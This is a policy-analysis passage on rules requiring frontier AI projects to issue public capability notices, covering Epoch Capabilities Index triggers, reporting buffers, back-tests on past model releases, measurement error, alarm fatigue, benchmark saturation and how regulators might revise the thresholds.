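Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber ability. The cyber index uses many tests that the general one leaves out, so applying clause 4 to it as well would provide a second way to catch a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber ability was stronger than its overall score suggested. However, scores for a single field can be noisy because Epoch AI will calculate them from as few as two benchmarks.

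### From overseers to the public

The overseers who receive the reports in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan can question the engineers, read the raw results and stop the work. A newspaper reader can't do any of that, so a public notice has to make sense without follow-up questions.

Clause 2 needs the most adjustment because its figure depends on secret training recipes. An evaluator who has seen the recipes should sign the figure, and the notice should give only its ratio to the last reported model's figure.

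Overseers also need some news faster than the public does. For unexpected capabilities, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AGI project could alert its overseers within an hour and still take four business days to issue the public notice.

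The biggest difference is that a board can halt a training run on the day it receives a worrying report, whereas the public can only press politicians, who may take months to act.

### How far below the halting line

Hastings-Woodhouse gives no figure for the "significant buffer" she wants between the reporting level and the halting level. One way to estimate it is:

buffer = pace × response time + largest likely gain in one model + margin for error

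Suppose a law halts work at an ECI score of 190, and the government needs 90 days to respond to a notice. At Anthropic's recent pace of 28.8 points a year, a project gains about 7 points in that time. The first model to cross the reporting line might overshoot it by 8 points, roughly the gain of Claude Mythos Preview. Adding 3 points for measurement error gives a buffer of 18 points, so the project should report at 172. If the pace were 14 points a year, a buffer of about 14 points would be enough.

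Named capabilities rarely have a scale like this, so an easier test has to provide the buffer. For Astra's cyber ability, the easier test gave only 25 days' warning before OpenAI confirmed the Critical level.

*The Closing Window* gives a reason to set the reporting lines low. It argues that governments need to know they should restrain development before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research, because once such systems exist, governments would have to monitor how they are run as well as how developers train new ones. It also warns that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk. If nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, a reporting line with only a narrow buffer could easily be set above that point.

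In the interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked about it. One said that any threshold fixed now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, and worried that a ban might block harmless progress. This objection is stronger against a line that halts work than against one that requires a report, because a misplaced reporting line doesn't stop useful work and only makes the project issue one unnecessary notice.

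### Six notices in two years

Clause 4 is the easiest part of the draft to test on past data, because Epoch AI lists every model that set a new record on the index, whoever made it. The test starts from GPT-4's score of 126.19 in March 2023. After each notice, the best score on that day becomes the new baseline.

| Date of notice | Model | ECI score | Gain since the last notice |
|---|---|---|---|
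| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 10.45 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | 6.03 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 7.33 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 5.07 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 6.64 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | About 5.3 |

The rule would have produced no notices for 18 months and then one about every five months. OpenAI made all six models, so testing the rule on OpenAI's releases alone gives the same dates.

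Two of the six are very close calls. GPT-5.2 Pro passed by 0.07 points. Astra came out after Epoch AI compiled this list, and its separately published score is rounded. If the unrounded score is below 166.71, Astra did not meet the trigger.

A model's score can also change between editions of the index. The standard version of GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in an early edition from Epoch AI, 153.8 in a later one and 153.3 in the September list. That range is about a third of the trigger.

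Small revisions to scores can change the dates of notices without changing how many there are. In June 2025, o3-pro fell 0.16 points short of the trigger. If o1's score had been 0.2 points lower, o3-pro would have set off the third notice, and the fourth and fifth would have moved to November 2025 and March 2026, but there would still have been six notices.

The wording of the baseline matters much more:

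| How the rule measures a five-point gain | Notices |
|---|---|
| From the last notice under clause 4 | 6 |
| From the last quarterly report | 3 |
| From the previous record, in a single step | 2 |

The single-step version would have required announcements only for o1-mini and o1, both in 2024. The record then rose by another 24 points in 12 steps, none larger than 4.5 points. Developers now release improved models so often that the median model has kept the lead for only about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

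The quarterly version fails because a project that gains 14 points a year gains only 3.5 in a quarter. If every quarterly report reset the baseline, the project could keep up that pace for years without meeting the trigger. On the real data, this version requires no notice after December 2025, although the record rose by 12 points. Clause 4 therefore measures gains only from the last notice "under this clause".

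The test is seriously limited because Epoch AI's list covers only released models and dates them by release. The list omits Mythos Preview, the best-documented capability jump of the period, although its gain on Anthropic's own version of the index would have met clause 4 in spring 2026. The rule would generally have fired earlier than the table suggests if it had been applied to internal models.

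### False alarms and missed gains

Suppose that errors in a measured gain follow a bell curve with a standard error of 1.5 points, so that about two thirds of measurements fall within 1.5 points of the truth. The chance of a notice then depends on the true gain and on where the trigger sits:

| True gain | Trigger at 3.5 points | Trigger at 5 points | Trigger at 6.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
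| 3.5 | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| 6.5 | 98% | 84% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 98% | 84% |

With a trigger at 5 points, a true gain of 3.5 points sets off a notice 16% of the time, and the rule misses a true gain of 6.5 points equally often. Lowering the trigger to 3.5 points cuts those misses to 2%, but then half of true 3.5-point gains set off a notice. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better measurement.

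The real standard error may be larger than 1.5 points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro extends about 3 points either way, which implies a standard error of 1.8 for that one score. If the errors in two such scores were independent, the gain between them would have a standard error of about 2.5, and both error rates would rise from 16% to 27%. Scores from the same tests probably share some errors, which would bring the gain's standard error below 2.5.

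For a project that gains 14 points a year, an error of 1.5 points shifts the date of a notice by about 39 days. If the rule misses a true gain of 6.5 points and the next model is 2 points better, the missed gain still counts, so the total is 8.5 points. The chance of missing the next model too is then 1%, assuming independent errors.

A lucky score can delay the next notice. If testers measure a true gain of 3.5 points as 5.2, the new baseline is 1.7 points too high, and the next model needs a true gain of 6.7 points to trigger a notice. The evaluator should therefore retest each reported model and use the average score as the baseline.

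### Too many notices

Alarm fatigue sets in when people receive so many warnings that they stop reading them. Clause 4 applies to each project separately, so the public would receive more than six notices. The next table applies Clause 4 and the eight-point trigger from earlier examples to models that four companies released between 12 September 2024 and 3 September 2026.

| Company | Notices at 5 points | Notices at 8 points |
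|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 |
| xAI | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 12 |

Seventeen notices in two years is one every six weeks, and clause 1 would add 16 quarterly reports a year. Readers would soon see most of them as routine. They would often be right, because a company that only keeps pace with the industry gains five points about every four months.

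Raising the trigger to eight points removes fewer than a third of the notices and delays many of the others. A better revision would put every notice in a public register and send alerts only for the unusual ones. Alerts might go out when a gain arrives at least three months ahead of schedule or when a project reports a capability on the list.

A regulator should also hesitate to raise the trigger just because notices have become frequent. A project must issue fewer than three gain notices a year if it advances 14 points a year, and nearly six if it advances 28.8. More frequent notices are a sign that progress has sped up, and a higher trigger would hide that.

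### Which schedule counts

"Ahead of schedule" depends on the baseline pace. The six notices look very different against Epoch AI's two estimates, 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 since the first reasoning models:

| Notice | Compared with 6 points a year | Compared with 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 3 months early | Not applicable |
| o1 | 9 months early | 2 months early |
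| GPT-5 | 7 months early | 1 month late |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6 months early | On time |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 months early | 1 month early |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 months early | On time |

All six notices would have produced an alert with the old pace as the baseline, so readers would have learned nothing from the alerts. None would have produced one with the new pace, including the notice for o1, which helped to start the acceleration. Testing the rule against the new pace is also partly circular, because Epoch AI calculated that pace from most of these same models.

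Updating the baseline at scheduled reviews would keep the alerts informative. Between reviews, the baseline should stay fixed, as Anterola and colleagues advise. Each notice should then give the time ahead of the current baseline and the time ahead of the original one. A reader in September 2026 would have learned that Astra was on time by the standards of the past two years but six months early by those of 2023.

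### When a test wears out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI gives Astra's score as 98% and says that the model "saturates" the test.

The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so some of the rise may be due to the corrections. Each of the 43 problems is worth 2.3 percentage points, and the next model can beat Astra by only about one problem, however much better it is.

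A regulator can estimate in advance how long a test will last. Under the formula behind the ECI, the expected score climbs from 10% to 90% while capability rises by

2 × ln 9 / α

where α is the benchmark's slope. For the ARC-AGI puzzles, with a slope of 0.21, this is 21 points. A project gaining 14 points a year would cross that range in 18 months, and one gaining 28.8 would take less than 9. Someone has to start writing the replacement well before then.

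The rule should call for a new test when any of these signs appears:

- The best score passes 90% of what is achievable. On SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tasks put the ceiling at about 84%, this point comes at 76%.
- Models that differ clearly on other tests get almost the same score on this one.
- Scores on newly written tasks are much lower than scores on the old ones.
- An audit finds more faulty tasks than a limit set in the rule.

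The bottom of the scale needs a similar check. As Ho and colleagues point out, a model can get about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test by guessing, so a rise from 20% to 27% may mean nothing.

### Linking the old test to the new one

A replacement test is useful for measuring gains only if some models have been scored on both tests. Epoch AI found it hard to compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 directly because most benchmarks on which GPT-3 had meaningful scores were saturated before GPT-5 came out. For example, o3 had already scored 93% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

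Retesting the older models would fix this, but it isn't always possible. Epoch AI couldn't obtain results for the original version of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The rule should therefore require each project to keep a working copy of the last model it reported, along with the harness used to test it, and to let the evaluator run new tests on that model.

Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The first model to do well would then be rated too highly and might trigger a notice that later data would not support.

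A new test should therefore run alongside the old one for at least six months before a result on the new test alone can require a project to issue a notice. By the end of that period, at least five models should have scored between 10% and 90% on both tests. If models improve too quickly for this, the evaluator can test smaller or older models, which are more likely to score in that range on the old test, and look for a few that also score above 10% on the new one.

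### Who may change the rule

A legislature is too slow to revise test scores itself. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update its compute threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, which don't need a full vote of Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this as a model for letting regulators revise thresholds quickly. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend changes to the state's definitions.

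Every six months, an expert panel could propose changes to the rule for capability notices, and a public office could decide on them within 60 days. Projects could comment on the changes but not veto them. The office should be able to lower a trigger at once, because the worst result is a few extra notices. Before raising a trigger, it should publish its reasons and run the proposed version on the previous two years of data, so that everyone can see which notices would no longer have been required.

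The panel should also look for capability jumps that the rule missed, which can be revealed by their effects outside the project. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. A rise like that without an earlier notice would suggest that a listed test was too hard or that a project had not run it.

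### If nobody acts

Elections, budget disputes and lawsuits can delay reviews, so the rule needs defaults that take effect without anyone's decision. Clause 4 still works well when a review is late, because it compares each model with an earlier one. Fixed compute levels become outdated within a few years, as do scores on tests that no longer distinguish between models.

If a test shows one of the signs of wear and has no replacement after six months, every model that beats the project's previous best score on the ECI should require a notice until the test is replaced. For OpenAI, that would have meant 11 notices instead of 6 over the two years in the back-test. That number is tolerable for a short time, and the extra notices give both the company and the regulator a reason to finish the new test. If the ECI itself stopped being published, each new model that the project approved for internal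 use should require a notice.

Another possible default is for the rule to expire unless the legislature renews it. That would remove an obsolete rule, but it would also give a project a reason to delay the review.

### A rule for a single state project

If one state project did all the leading work, the public would receive one series of notices instead of four. Alarm fatigue would be a smaller problem, so the trigger could be lower than five points.

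Revisions would be harder to trust because the government that runs the project would also be setting the level at which it had to report. Changes should therefore need the legislature's approval, and the stricter default should apply until it votes. The legislature's auditors would also have to run the back-test, because only the project would have the old scores.

Such a project would have some planned times to publish. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's board to approve each model by a supermajority at four stages: before pre-training, after pre-training, before internal use, and before the model receives new permissions. If the project had to publish its latest results a fixed number of days before each vote, the public would see them while the board could still refuse approval.
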